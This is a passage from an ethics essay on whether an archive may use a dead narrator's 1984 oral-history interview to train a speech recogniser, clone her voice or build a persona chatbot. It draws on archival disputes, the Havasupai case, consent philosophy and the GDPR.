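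The profession's written rule was also looser than Alaska's practice. *Her Own Version of History* (Dickey, 2017) quotes the Oral History Association's 2009 guidance on media that did not exist at the time of an interview. Under that guidance, people working with oral history were to assess carefully whether the release applied to the new format and decide on that basis whether to proceed. An archive could follow that rule without contacting the narrator. The Association replaced the whole document in 2018, and Gluck, in the introduction to the new version, calls each edition a product of its time.

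In the 1984 case, the archive posted the interview in 2009, and the mill worker lived until 2011. If the staff had followed Ritchie's advice and written to her, she could have answered for herself and might have mentioned other uses she would or would not accept. Asking a narrator about one new technology may be an archive's last chance to learn her views on later ones.

### A transcript that changed after publication

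Dickey's own subject is the interviews with the Guerrilla Girls, a feminist art collective whose members wear gorilla masks and use the names of dead women artists. In 2007 and 2008, the Smithsonian's Archives of American Art recorded seven interviews with fourteen current and former members, under their pseudonyms. The Archives normally lets narrators correct a transcript before putting it online. Staff mailed transcripts to two founding members, "Frida Kahlo" and "Käthe Kollwitz", at the only addresses they had, heard nothing for years, and then published the interviews online.

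Two members of the Guerrilla Girls asked to correct the transcript of their interview only after the art historian Anna Chave cited the transcripts in an article in *Art Journal*. The archive agreed and replaced the old transcript with the corrected one. Chave called the decision "anti-archival", since readers could no longer see online the version she had used. The two members also objected to what other Guerrilla Girls had said about them in separate interviews. The archive later changed its policies and how it explains the review process to artists.

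The members' right to review did little for them until a stranger used their words. The archive had treated silence as approval, which was partly excusable because it could not publish anything if an unanswered letter always blocked publication. Keeping both versions online with dates would probably have served everyone better. A developer who had already built a persona model from the first transcript would have had no reason to know a second one existed.

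### On Our Backs comes offline

The women in *On Our Backs*, a lesbian feminist pornographic magazine that ran from 1984 to 2004, had agreed to appear in print. Reveal Digital, which digitises alternative periodicals for libraries, later put the magazine on the web, where anyone could see pictures that had once reached a limited readership. Tara Robertson, a librarian, objected that the women's consent to print did not cover the web.

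Northeastern University Library's *digitization* summarises Robertson's blog post, which called for stronger ethical guidelines and a better takedown policy. Robertson also wanted the company to work with the people who appear in the magazine, and cited their right to be forgotten. A copyright licence from the publisher could not resolve these concerns, just as a transfer of copyright in an interview does not settle whether an archive may imitate the narrator.

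Reveal Digital took the magazine offline in 2016. Robertson (2022) was glad that Reveal Digital had widened its consultation beyond the organisations paying for the work to include contributors, publishers, archives and others, but still worried about whose voices would count most.

When Reveal Digital took down the whole run of *On Our Backs*, it removed a record of a community that mainstream libraries mostly ignored, including the work of contributors who may have been proud to be online. It could instead have blurred or withheld particular pages on request, but each woman would first have had to discover that she was on the site. The harm Robertson objected to came from who could now find the pictures and how easily, since the pictures themselves were unchanged and no false statement was involved.

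An oral history is usually less exposing than a nude photograph, but some narrators tell interviewers things they would not want an employer or a grandchild to find. Robertson's case supports asking for consent again when the audience changes sharply, even if the recording stays the same. It also shows that taking material down can work. Because one company ran the site, a single decision ended the official publication, though readers may have already saved copies.

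### The Belfast tapes

The Belfast Project tested whether a promise of secrecy would protect narrators better than a vague purpose clause. Starting in 2001, researchers for Boston College recorded former members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) and other paramilitary groups talking about the conflict in Northern Ireland. Some interviewees described crimes for which they or their friends could still go to prison, and the project promised to keep their accounts secret until they died.

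Accounts of the exact promise differ. George (2013) reports in *The American Archivist* that interviewers promised absolute confidentiality, which American law does not recognise. According to Courthouse News' *Britain Inches Closer Toward Confidential IRA Interviews*, the interviewees' contracts guaranteed confidentiality "to the extent that American law allows". A former paramilitary in Belfast could easily have found those words reassuring, though a lawyer would read them as a warning that a court might order the tapes released.

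In 2011 the US Justice Department subpoenaed the college on behalf of the British government, under a treaty between the two countries. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explains that police were investigating the death of Jean McConville, a Belfast mother of ten whom the Provisional IRA suspected of informing and murdered in 1972. Courthouse News reported that the subpoenas named two interviewees, Brendan Hughes and Dolours Price, and also demanded any other interview with information about McConville's abduction and death.

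Ed Moloney, the project's director, and Anthony McIntyre, who worked with him, tried to join the case and stop the release. Their lawyer argued that promises of confidentiality had made the project possible. A timeline at Internet Scout lists other objectors, including the American Civil Liberties Union, the American Sociological Association and Senator John Kerry, who asked the Secretary of State to have the subpoenas withdrawn. Letters Blogatory's *Belfast Project Update* notes that after the first defeats in court, critics began to blame Boston College for not warning interviewees of the legal risk.

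In December 2011 a federal judge ordered the college to hand over interviews. Jaschik (2013), in *Win for History Scholars*, reports that the appeals court reduced the number from 85 to 11 but refused to give confidential scholarship more protection than most other documents. In 2019 a Belfast judge excluded the recordings from the trial of Ivor Bell, a veteran republican accused over McConville's murder, and the court cleared him.

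McConville's children had a strong claim to know what happened to their mother, and few people would want archives to be able to hide evidence of murder. The interviewees could argue that they would not have spoken if they had known the limits on confidentiality. Both positions can be valid, which is why the failure to explain those limits before recording was so serious. The Oral History Association's social justice guidelines now require interviewers to tell vulnerable narrators that third parties might interfere.

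An archive can use contracts to bind itself, its staff and its visitors, but not prosecutors. Each additional copy of a closed interview is also another copy that a court could order someone to hand over. If an archive sends restricted tapes to an outside company for transcription or training, the company may receive a subpoena too, and it may have less reason than the archive to fight it.

### Survivors' records in Canada

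The Belfast interviewees lost control because a court put a criminal investigation first. In *Canada (Attorney General) v. Fontaine* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada let survivors of residential schools keep control of their accounts, though the government wanted the accounts preserved. More than 150,000 First Nations, Inuit and Métis children had to attend these schools between the 1860s and the 1990s. Religious organisations ran the schools with government money, and staff and others abused thousands of the children.

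Under a settlement reached in 2006, survivors of serious abuse could claim compensation at private hearings, where they had to describe the abuse and its effects on their lives to an adjudicator. The government kept copies of the application forms, hearing transcripts and medical reports. *SCC rules residential school survivors’ testimony should be kept private* (Robinson, 2017) reports more than 37,000 claims.

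Survivors gave these accounts to obtain compensation, and nobody planned for the public to hear them, so the records were not oral histories. Together, though, they make up an enormous body of testimony. The government wanted to send them to the national archives. Eagle Feather News' *Supreme Court to decide if IAP survivor stories to be destroyed* reports that the National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation also wanted to preserve them. One supporter of preservation told the newspaper that the process was meant to serve education and healing as well as compensation. Several Catholic institutions argued that the centre should also need their consent before receiving any account. Law Times quotes the Ontario appeal court as saying the issue was whether survivors control these stories "or whether others do".

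In 2014 the supervising judge ordered the records destroyed after 15 years, unless claimants chose to have theirs archived. The Ontario court largely upheld the order in 2016, and the Supreme Court dismissed the government's appeal on 6 October 2017. It found that survivors had relied on assurances of confidentiality and that the hearings could not have worked without those assurances. The court gave no weight to a claimants' guide that mentioned federal archiving law, because the guide was not part of the settlement and conflicted with the promise of privacy.

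The court also accepted that the order could go against the wishes of survivors who had died before anyone offered them the choice, since some might have wanted their accounts kept. It called this "a lesser injustice" than disclosing records that most claimants had expected never to share. *In Defence of Canada (Attorney General) v. Fontaine*, a law review comment, points out that survivors can use the retention period to pass their stories to the national centre.

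Under this rule, historians will lose first-hand evidence of a national crime, and survivors who never hear about the choice will lose their say in it. Neither loss can be reversed. The order therefore depends heavily on a notice programme that reaches survivors, some of whom are elderly or live in remote places.

Staff in Fairbanks may publish an interview when they can't find anyone to ask, whereas in Canada a survivor's testimony is destroyed if the survivor doesn't respond. Both defaults make sense, because the Alaskan narrators had mostly spoken for an archive and the survivors had spoken in confidence. The right default depends on what the speaker was led to expect. The mill worker expected people to hear her tape, which favours keeping it available. But she had no expectations about a program that answers in her name, and neither default was designed for that.

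### New questions for old interviews

Historians routinely reread other people's interviews, and usually nobody minds. Bornat (2008), in *Crossing Boundaries with Secondary Analysis*, mentions researchers who reused Paul Thompson's British life-story interviews to study smoking and convenience foods. The narrators had not specifically agreed to those subjects, but probably few of them would complain.

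Bornat's own reanalysis was more sensitive. In the early 1990s the sociologist Margot Jefferys and two colleagues interviewed 73 pioneers of geriatric medicine in Britain. The doctors gave spoken and written consent, some corrected their transcripts, and the recordings went to the British Library. They had agreed to record their careers with a respected researcher who had taken part in many of the events herself. Bornat used the interviews to study recruitment, including racism and prejudice in the medical hierarchy. She admits that the doctors might well have refused this use if asked.

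She concludes that informed consent has limits, because nobody can know how an interview will look to later researchers. A veto would also have let established doctors hide evidence of discrimination, at the expense of the South Asian doctors who had worked under them. For *Revisiting the Archives*, Bornat, Raghuram and Henry (2012) read the old interviews alongside new ones from 2007 to 2009 with South Asian geriatricians, so that people who were not the focus of the first project could describe the same profession.

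Some sociologists doubt that old interviews can be soundly reused, whatever the narrators agreed to. Martin Hammersley argued that an interviewer knows things about an encounter that never reach the archive. Natasha Mauthner and colleagues returned to their own earlier studies and found that even they could not recover the original context. Bornat accepts much of this but replies that it applies to every historical source, and that the original interviewers missed things too. The sociologists' objection is more damaging to a persona model, because the model hides gaps that a historian can point out.

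Reanalysis can also expose interviewers. In the 1960s Dennis Marsden interviewed single mothers and deposited his notes, which included disparaging remarks about the women's appearance, homes and language. When Tanya Evans and Pat Thane reread the notes decades later, Marsden was alive to discuss what he had written and how attitudes had changed. Bornat warns that researchers who fear such scrutiny may edit their notes before depositing them, leaving archives with less honest material.

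Developers could cite Bornat's argument for support, since she defends a use that narrators might have rejected. But her project depended on the doctors' exact words, and a persona model that softened their answers about Asian applicants would have replaced the evidence that made the interviews worth rereading.

### Publishing an interview and training on it

Request A resembles the training on Holocaust testimony, and it would expose the mill worker less than the archive's website already does. An archive that posted the tape without hesitation in 2009 would need a particular reason to refuse to let a recogniser be trained on it now.

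A chatbot would expose her more than the web does. On a tape, a remark about a neighbour may come forty minutes in, where few listeners will reach it. A visitor to Request C's exhibit could ask what she thought of the people next door. Robertson's argument applies even more strongly here, because the chatbot makes her remarks easier for strangers to find, even when it repeats them accurately.

Takedown is only a partial remedy for voice and persona models. A company can delete a persona model's transcript or a voice adapter, much as Reveal Digital took down the magazine, but someone has to know who holds the files, and the company has to cooperate.

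None of the earlier disputes involved invented speech. The Guerrilla Girls could point to a sentence in a transcript and ask the archive to correct it, and anyone who doubted the result could check the audio. The Belfast interviewees feared the consequences of things they had really said. If Bornat's geriatricians disliked her reading, they could have replied by quoting the same interviews. An invented sentence has no original recording to check it against. An archive can therefore learn little about Request B or C from permission to publish, even if the narrator herself gave it and it covered the whole internet.

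A recording saved from a website is still recognisably the interview, and its holder can delete it, but the developer of a recogniser has no equivalent file to delete for one speaker. The only sure way to remove a speaker is to retrain the recogniser without that person's tape, which is expensive, and the archive can rarely demand it.

The Canadian order worked because the documents and the institutions holding them were known. If a laboratory had trained a speech recogniser on the hearing transcripts and recordings during the 15-year retention period, the recogniser would still have used what it learned from survivors who never agreed to let anyone keep their accounts, even after the government destroyed every document on schedule.

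## Whether old consent reaches an unforeseen use

An archive that wants to rely on the mill worker's 1984 signature has to know which uses she agreed to. *The Scope of Consent* (Dougherty, 2021) defines the scope of a person's consent as the range of actions the person permits by giving it. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* gives the example of an owner who invites a friend to stay in a summer house while it is empty. The friend may obviously sleep there, but it is less obvious whether the friend may bring a partner or a dog.

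Courts face a similar problem when they interpret old contracts, but a use can be lawful under a contract and still give the signer a fair complaint. Scientists and research participants have argued about such complaints for longer than archivists have, and one dispute over stored blood raises most of the points that matter for recorded testimony.

### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai are a small Native American tribe who live in Supai Village, at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, to look into an apparent epidemic of diabetes. Martin approached Therese Markow, a geneticist who also wanted to study schizophrenia. In *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), the Arizona Court of Appeals recounts that Martin told her the Havasupai would probably not be interested in a schizophrenia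 study, but did not rule one out, and that she applied almost immediately for a grant to study schizophrenia in the tribe. The court had to view the facts in the tribe's favour at that stage of the case.

From 1990 the researchers took blood from more than 200 people. *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents* (Drabiak-Syed, 2010) reconstructs what the donors agreed to, mainly from an investigation that the university and the tribe commissioned together. More than a hundred donors signed forms for a project called "Medical Genetics at Havasupai", agreeing that its purpose was "to study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". Martin had repeatedly told the Tribal Council that the project was only about diabetes. In 1991 Daniel Benyshek took over the collection, noticed that people were reluctant to sign, and began accepting spoken consent after describing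 a diabetes study to them. Markow maintains that Benyshek did collect written forms, which were lost when she changed universities.

The researchers soon concluded that genes could not explain the diabetes, but they and others went on using the blood. Of 23 papers and dissertations that drew on it, 15 dealt with schizophrenia, inbreeding or ancient migration from Asia. The Havasupai believe their people originated in the Grand Canyon. In 2003 Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, went to hear a doctoral student present some of this work and asked whether he had permission. The tribe then banned the university's staff from its reservation, and the tribe and some of its members sued.

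A federal judge dismissed the Havasupai donors' claim about informed consent. The judge reasoned that the donors had agreed to the needle and understood that contact, so their consent would have held even if they had been lied to about the research. The state appeals court later revived the lawsuits on a procedural point, but no court ruled on whether the donors had permitted the other studies. In April 2010 the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe. Mello and Wolf (2010) point out in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* that the settlement left open what counts as adequate consent to store samples for possibly unrelated research.

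Markow has denied wrongdoing and argued that the form's wording allowed researchers to study any disease or behavioural problem among the Havasupai. The science writer Ricki Lewis went further and wrote that the alleged wrongs "never happened". The Center for Genetics and Society's *Havasupai, HeLa, and the Fallacy of Neutral Science* replies that Lewis does not appear to have talked to any member of the tribe.

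The mill worker's archive could end up in a similar dispute. Its consent form is broadly worded, but the interviewer's spoken explanation was probably narrower. Unlike the researchers in the Havasupai case, though, her interviewer can't have withheld a plan to clone her voice, because no such plan existed then.

### Permission for uses nobody can picture

The developer's simplest argument takes the breadth of the form at face value:

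1. An adult can permit a whole class of uses without knowing each use in it.
2. The mill worker permitted a class of uses, the scholarly and educational ones.
3. Requests A, B and C belong to that class.
4. She therefore permitted them, although she could not have pictured them.

Medical researchers have defended the first premise. A biobank stores blood and tissue for studies that nobody has designed yet, so its staff cannot tell donors who will use a sample or why. Hansson and colleagues (2006), in *Should donors be allowed to give broad consent to future biobank research?*, recommend broad consent, which they place between agreement to one specified study and blanket consent to anything. They think it can cover research that nobody has thought of when the donor signs, provided the biobank handles personal information safely, donors can withdraw, and an ethics board approves new studies.

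They also claim that broad consent respects autonomy. Some people are happy to contribute to research without hearing the details, and a rule against this overrides their choice. Hansson later took part in a workshop at the US National Institutes of Health whose participants also supported broad consent. According to the Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics, the participants wanted biobanks to keep donors informed as far as possible after storing their samples.

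In *Broadening consent—and diluting ethics?*, Hofmann doubts that biobanks can meet the three conditions. Donors can't withdraw from a study they don't know they are in, and samples spread among laboratories that no single researcher controls. Ethics boards also miss problems, as when one in Norway approved a project that tested newborns for genes linked to diabetes, and the testing later turned out to breach the country's biotechnology law. Hofmann also thinks that Hansson and colleagues confuse autonomy with liberty, because people are free to sign without understanding, but they need some understanding of what they are deciding for the decision to be autonomous.

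Even supporters of broad consent set limits. Hansson and colleagues reject blanket consent because it might let samples go to commercial or political projects, such as helping immigration authorities identify people's ethnic origin. Hofmann finds this position awkward because, if broad consent is respectful because it leaves people's choices unrestricted, blanket consent should be even more respectful.

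Request A is the closest of the three to biobank research. The mill worker's speech would go into a pool, and the finished recogniser would reveal nothing about her. The archive could keep the clips secure and ask a committee to review the project, although she can no longer withdraw. The second premise is the weak point, because a biobank donor is told that future studies are unknown and accepts that, while the mill worker, as far as anyone can tell, signed a form with two broad adjectives and was told nothing about uses that didn't exist yet. Broad wording is poor evidence of broad consent unless someone explained how much the wording covered. The Havasupai forms have the same problem.

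For Requests B and C, the third premise fails as well. Broad consent lets scientists study a donor's blood in unexpected ways, but it doesn't let them issue statements in her name, a permission no biobank has needed.

### Waiving particular norms

In *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), Manson and O'Neill argue that consent waives particular norms. For example, people have a standing obligation not to cut one another. A patient who agrees to an operation waives that obligation for one surgeon and one procedure, and every other obligation stays in force. On this view, the standard for consent depends on what is being waived, so open-heart surgery calls for a more demanding standard than taking a pulse.

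On this argument, consent sets aside only the norms it concerns. By signing the form, the mill worker set aside the norms against keeping a private conversation, letting strangers hear it and quoting it in print. Speaking in her voice and crediting her with new opinions would breach other norms, which she left in place. This holds even though the clone could not exist without a recording she willingly made. Similarly, a patient's consent to an operation doesn't cover an experiment on the tissue the surgeon removes, even though the experiment depends on the operation.

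This also explains what seems wrong with the federal ruling on the Havasupai claim. The judge dealt with the norm against sticking a needle into someone, which the donors had certainly waived, but they were complaining about what researchers later learned and published.

Manson and O'Neill hold that consent can never be fully specific, and that more specific consent is not always better. They also worry about pressure on researchers to seek permission again whenever they reuse data. They would rather look at what people do with information than at which category it belongs to, so a recording would not be off limits just because it contains a voice. Request A looks acceptable on this approach, because training the recogniser involves copying her speech, which she allowed, and little else that anyone could object to.

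Requests B and C get much the same result as they did under the oral historians' rule about staying true to a narrator's words. The clone and the chatbot violate the norm against false attribution whenever their output goes beyond her transcript.

Forging a letter was an offence against its supposed author long before computers, so the mill worker had a norm against false attribution to keep in force in 1984, even though none yet existed against voice cloning. A developer could more plausibly defend the exhibit by pointing to the label on the wall. If visitors know that a program wrote the replies, they aren't attributing the words to her, just as readers don't attribute a novelist's invented dialogue to a historical figure. But this defence works only to the extent that visitors take the replies as fiction, and an exhibition team that wanted fiction would not need her name.

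It is hard to tell where Manson and O'Neill would draw these lines. A 2008 review on the Lerner Reviews blog praises their book's subtlety but complains that it has almost no case studies.

### What the words could reasonably permit

Even a waiver needs interpreting, and philosophers disagree about whose understanding of it counts. Woodard sets out three positions. On the mental view, consent is a state of mind and covers exactly the actions the person means to permit. Alexander, Hurd and Westen (2016), in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, defend the view that consent is an attitude a person can have without telling anybody. On the communication view, consent covers whatever the other person correctly understands the consent-giver to be permitting. Dougherty rejects both and holds that the scope of consent depends on evidence.

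Woodard explains why with another dog example. The owner of the summer house says "Please, bring your dog!" believing that the friend has a golden retriever, but the dog is a labrador. The friend surely has permission to bring it, even if the owner had privately decided to keep labradors out. Dougherty thinks that when people's public words conflict with their private intentions, the public meaning should take priority.

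*Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent* (Ichikawa, 2022) quotes in full Dougherty's Due Diligence Principle, which has two tests. The evidence already available must sufficiently support the interpretation that the person intended the consent to apply to the action, and so must the evidence that proper checking would turn up. This evidence may include conventions, context and knowledge of the person. How strong it must be depends partly on what would happen if the interpretation were wrong.

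The argument against Requests B and C is that the mill worker's consent reaches only as far as the evidence supports, once the archive has checked properly. That evidence is the form, the opening of the tape, the archive's correspondence and what people in 1984 expected an archive to do with interviews. All of it points to listening, quotation and teaching, and none to imitation, so her consent does not cover a voice clone or a chatbot. It is uncertain whether her consent covers Request A, but a mistake there would do her less harm, so weaker evidence may be enough.

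If the tape ended with the woman saying, "Use it however you like, I'll be gone by then," her words would considerably strengthen the case for Request A, and perhaps settle it. They would help the case for the chatbot less, because anyone who heard them in 1984 would have taken "it" to mean her interview, which does not include a program's opinions about a later strike. A proper check would also include calling the interviewer, if still alive, and asking the woman's daughter what she remembers.

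Under the mental view, the woman's consent might extend to a chatbot if she had some general intention, such as permitting anything that helped people understand the mill. If she thought only of students in a reading room, her consent covers only that use. Nobody can now find out which it was except through the same evidence that Dougherty would use, so an archivist can work with that evidence whichever theory is true.

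Ichikawa accepts that people have a duty to check what someone has consented to, but disagrees with Dougherty that checking can change what the consent covers. If a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, the Due Diligence Principle puts the biopsy outside the patient's consent until the doctor has looked into what the patient meant. The biopsy then comes within the consent, although the patient has done nothing more. The result would be odder still for the archive, because a letter that turned up in its files in 2026 could enlarge the permission of a woman who died in 2011. On Ichikawa's account, the letter would only reveal what she had permitted all along. An archive that cloned her voice without looking for the letter would have been reckless about her rights, even if it turned out not to have violated them. Ichikawa's account seems better, though the archive has to search its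 files on either one.

Woodard's main worry is that the principle gives little guidance in real disputes, because the two sides will disagree about which evidence it is reasonable to count. They did in the Havasupai case, where Markow relied on the printed words and the tribe on the spoken ones. Dougherty gives neither kind automatic priority, so the answer may differ between donors. Those who met Benyshek heard only about diabetes. Some of the earlier donors had met Kevin Zuerlein, a psychiatrist, who recalled mentioning schizophrenia and depression as examples of complicated diseases, so one could argue that their consent covered the schizophrenia research. The migration studies are much harder to defend for any donor, because a theory about who crossed from Asia has nothing to do with a disorder.

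### Uses that differ in a morally important way

In other work, Hansson, Gert Helgesson and colleagues went beyond broad consent, arguing that researchers could use samples given for cancer research in other studies because the donors had not refused. Hofmann objects that if someone lets a charity take £900 from their bank account for cancer research, the charity can't take £9,000 on the ground that the gift shows a positive attitude to the cause.

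Objectors to voice and persona models can build on that reply:

1. Permission for one use carries over to another only if the two are alike in the ways that matter morally.
2. Inventing speech for someone differs from replaying her speech in a way that matters morally.
3. An archive that has permission to replay an interview therefore needs new consent before anyone invents speech from it.

Every later use of a recording differs somehow from the earlier ones, and it is hard to say which differences matter. Putting a cassette on the web changed its audience from a few scholars to anyone, yet very few of the Alaskan narrators and relatives objected when the university asked them. If every change of that size required new consent, archives would spend nearly all their time requesting it.

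The migration research in Arizona bore on the tribe's religious belief that its people originated in the canyon, and the inbreeding and schizophrenia studies risked stigma for everyone in the small tribe. Removing the donors' names would not have prevented either problem. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* notes that stigma can attach to a group as long as the samples carry the group's name, and that unexpected research can break the participants' trust. The researchers might well have thought that one genetic study was much like another, because they were using the same blood and similar methods. Outsiders are therefore unreliable judges of which differences are important.

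Invented speech is an easier case, because almost everyone, whatever their religion or politics, minds being credited with things they didn't say. An archive could check whether each proposal's output would attribute to her any statement she didn't make. Request A's would not, and neither would those of Requests B and C as long as they keep to her transcript.

Defenders of the chatbot may point out that archives already credit narrators with sentences they never spoke. A transcriber tidies the grammar, a translator puts a Portuguese-speaking weaver's words into English, and an actor may read the translation aloud in a documentary. So changing the wording can't be the whole problem. But a translator has to convey what the speaker said, and anyone who has the tape and knows the language can catch a mistake. Visitors could check a chatbot's paraphrases of the transcript in the same way, so the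 argument against the chatbot applies only to replies that go beyond paraphrase.

If Request C needs new consent and the only person who could give it is dead, the archive must refuse, find somebody with authority to decide for her, or justify the use without relying on consent.

### "She would have agreed"

People who propose a likeness of a dead relative or narrator often say that she would have loved it. This argument has two premises, that she would have said yes if asked and that nobody wrongs a person by doing what she would have agreed to.

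Ronald Dworkin's *The Original Position* (1973) makes the classic objection to relying on hypothetical consent. The philosopher John Rawls had defended principles of justice as the ones people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker kind of contract. In his example, two people playing poker find in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other expects to win and refuses. The first player can say that the second would have accepted this rule before the game, but that adds nothing to the argument that the rule is fair, which is the real reason to accept it.

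In Dworkin's other example, the owner of a painting doesn't know its value and would sell it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday the owner learns that it is valuable. The fact that the owner would have accepted $100 on Monday doesn't entitle a buyer to that price on Wednesday. Similarly, the mill worker might cheerfully have agreed if the interviewer had asked in 1984 whether a computer could use her tape, when her voice had no value to a software company and no one could have copied it. That hypothetical agreement shows very little about her attitude to a clone.

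Dworkin allows an exception. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may properly consider whether the man would accept a transfusion. If he would, he loses nothing by not being asked.

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, compares two unconscious patients who would refuse a transfusion, one because she is a Christian Scientist and the other because he fears needles. Transfusing the Christian Scientist seems much worse, because her refusal comes from a commitment central to her life, while the other patient may regard his fear as a nuisance. Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can matter when it shows whether a decision fits a person's deep commitments.

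Hypothetical consent, meaning what a person would have agreed to if asked, can't replace the person's right to have the final say, which Enoch calls sovereignty. Enoch's daughter sometimes refuses to pass him the salt at dinner because she is concerned for his health. Her refusal threatens none of his deep commitments, but whether to have salt is his decision. In a footnote, Enoch mentions an example by the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, of a colleague who would gladly lend you a book if you asked but would resent your taking it without asking.

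Many people probably feel about their voice as that colleague feels about the book. If so, the exhibition team can't justify Request B by guessing that the mill worker would have enjoyed it. The team might reply that she is dead and can no longer have a say, much like the unconscious patients for whom Enoch thinks sovereignty matters less. But the exhibition lacks the urgency of a doctor with minutes to save a life, because it can open next year with a different display.

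Evidence about her commitments is still useful, particularly when it suggests she would refuse. Suppose she spent much of the interview complaining that newspapers had made up quotations from strikers. An archive that heard this and then approved the chatbot would be acting against something she cared about deeply. Before the Arizona researchers drew any blood, Martin's warning to Markow gave them similar evidence that the Havasupai would not welcome a study of schizophrenia.

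An archive could not establish consent by building the persona model privately and asking it whether the speaker would have agreed, as a developer might suggest. The archive would have to create the likeness to learn whether it may create it, and the tape contains nothing about chatbots for the model to draw on.

Few people would doubt that she would have agreed to Request A. But as in the poker game, they would think so because the request would burden her very little and help other people. If those reasons are good enough, the archive can rely on them directly.

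### Her purpose was to be heard

Besides signing a form, the mill worker gave up an afternoon so that people would know what the mill had been like. Few visitors will listen to an hour of cassette, but a voice or a chatbot in a gallery could reach thousands. One could therefore argue that the archive honours her better by approving Requests B and C than by keeping a recording that almost nobody plays. This argument rests on an aim she really had, not on a guess about what she would have said, and it fits Enoch's view that people's deep commitments deserve respect even when nobody can ask them.

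The argument strongly supports uses that bring people to her words, such as playing the tape in the exhibition, cutting it into clips or hiring an actor to read from the transcript. It gives some support to a cloned voice that reads only what she said. It supports Request A if the recogniser will make old interviews easier to search, but not if the recogniser will go into a dictation product unconnected to the archive.

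The argument is weaker for Request C. Being heard means that other people learn what you have to say, but when the chatbot goes beyond the transcript, visitors would be learning what a language model produces. The exhibition team could test whether the chatbot also leads visitors to the recording by running it for a month beside a listening post and counting how many go on to play the tape. If most do, the team would have an honest reason for a version that stays close to the transcript, but if visitors leave satisfied with the chatbot alone, it would have replaced her.

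People can have an aim without accepting every way of pursuing it. Enoch's daughter serves her father's health by withholding the salt, but he still wants the salt. The Havasupai forms listed better understanding and treatment of diseases "in my family and tribe" as possible benefits of taking part. Schizophrenia research arguably served that aim, but it appalled many donors because they also cared about how other people saw the tribe. The mill worker also had more than one purpose. She wanted people to know about the mill, but she decided as she talked which parts of her life to leave out.

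### Uses that may need no consent

Another argument for Request A is that people need consent only for acts that would otherwise wrong somebody. Training a recogniser on one interview among hundreds reveals nothing about the narrator and attributes no new statements to her, while better transcription helps everybody who uses the archive. If so, the archive would be free to go ahead whatever her signature on the 1984 form covered.

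Hansson and colleagues make a version of this argument about medical research. They see the low risk of biobank studies as a reason to relax consent requirements. In the United States, federal rules on human subjects do not apply to research on samples that scientists have separated from donors' identities.

Hofmann objects that nobody can call the risk low when a biobank exists to allow studies that nobody has thought of yet. The danger comes from information, and the uses of information change. Swedish investigators identified the killer of Anna Lindh, the foreign minister, with the help of a biobank of samples taken to test for a metabolic disorder. The donors had not agreed to be in a police database, though few people will regret the result. Hofmann adds that such research benefits patients and society in general, while the participants and their relatives bear the risks.

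His objection is strong against giving the tape to a general speech corpus. A blood sample's label can at least be removed, but a recording of someone talking about her own life identifies her for as long as anyone can play it, and whoever holds the corpus may later use it for voice cloning. The objection is weaker against a recogniser that the archive trains itself, with the clips kept on its own computers and a rule against any other use, because the archive then knows what the use is. The low-risk argument therefore supports Request A on those terms, and the archive should refuse if the developer insists on taking the clips away.

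It doesn't support Requests B and C, which are meant to present the narrator to an audience and so can't be harmless in the way that a recogniser is. An exhibition team could still argue that the use has educational benefit. Hofmann counters that kind of reasoning by citing the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, which puts participants' well-being ahead of the interests of science and society. The mill worker's well-being is no longer at stake in any ordinary sense, but the reuse could make other people less willing to be interviewed. According to *NAM: Havasupai Tribe takes control of genetic material* (2012), the Arizona settlement made other tribes less willing to cooperate with researchers, and some wanted to stop working with genetic research institutions entirely.

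Hofmann also argues that broad consent should be called an authorisation, and defended as one, because it lacks the understanding that consent requires. An archive that allows Request A because it is nearly harmless could likewise call its decision an authorisation. Its records should state that the narrator did not consent to the training, and explain why the staff allowed it and what limits they set. Her daughter could then challenge those reasons instead of a strained reading of the word "scholarly".

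### The European test of compatible purposes

Since 2018, organisations in the European Union have had to answer a legal version of these questions. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone who collects information about an identifiable person must do so for specified purposes and may not go on to use it in a way that is incompatible with them. If the organisation has neither the person's consent to the new use nor a specific law that allows it, Article 6(4) requires it to consider, among other things:

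- any link between the old purpose and the new one;
- the context in which it collected the information, especially its relationship with the person;
- the nature of the information, with more care for sensitive matters such as health, religion or trade union membership;
- the possible consequences for the person;
- safeguards such as encryption, or replacing names with codes.

The GDPR would not normally cover the mill worker's archive, which is American, but it could cover the same interview if a narrator like her had recorded it in Dublin and were still alive. Request B has a clear link with the original purpose, since both are educational, but the other considerations mostly count against it. The narrator spoke to an interviewer who offered her an audience for her own words, the tape probably reveals whether she belonged to a union, and someone could use a leaked voice model to embarrass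 or defraud her family. Request C has the further problem that the GDPR requires personal information to be accurate, and an invented opinion attributed to a living woman is hard to call accurate.

Archives and researchers have more freedom. Further use for archiving in the public interest, scientific or historical research, or statistics counts as compatible with the original purpose if the organisation has suitable safeguards. This would let an Irish archive digitise the tape, and a university could probably rely on it to train a recogniser. An exhibition that plays invented sentences to visitors would be hard to justify as either archiving or research.

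How far the allowance reaches depends on the meaning of "research", which European governments were renegotiating in early 2026. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out the changes that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposed definition of scientific research was wide enough for companies to rely on when developing commercial AI. Drafts from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, kept the rule that such research needs no separate compatibility test, but proposed a narrower definition that requires research to be independent, contribute to the public interest and produce verifiable results. A university's recogniser would meet that definition more easily than a company's secret voice product.

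The GDPR does not protect information about dead people, though member states may make their own rules for it. In a country without such rules, the compatibility test would never have covered the mill worker, who died seven years before the GDPR began to apply. If she had died in 2020, her archive would have had to apply the test until her death but not afterward, even though the chatbot's effect on what people believe about her would be the same just before and just after she died.

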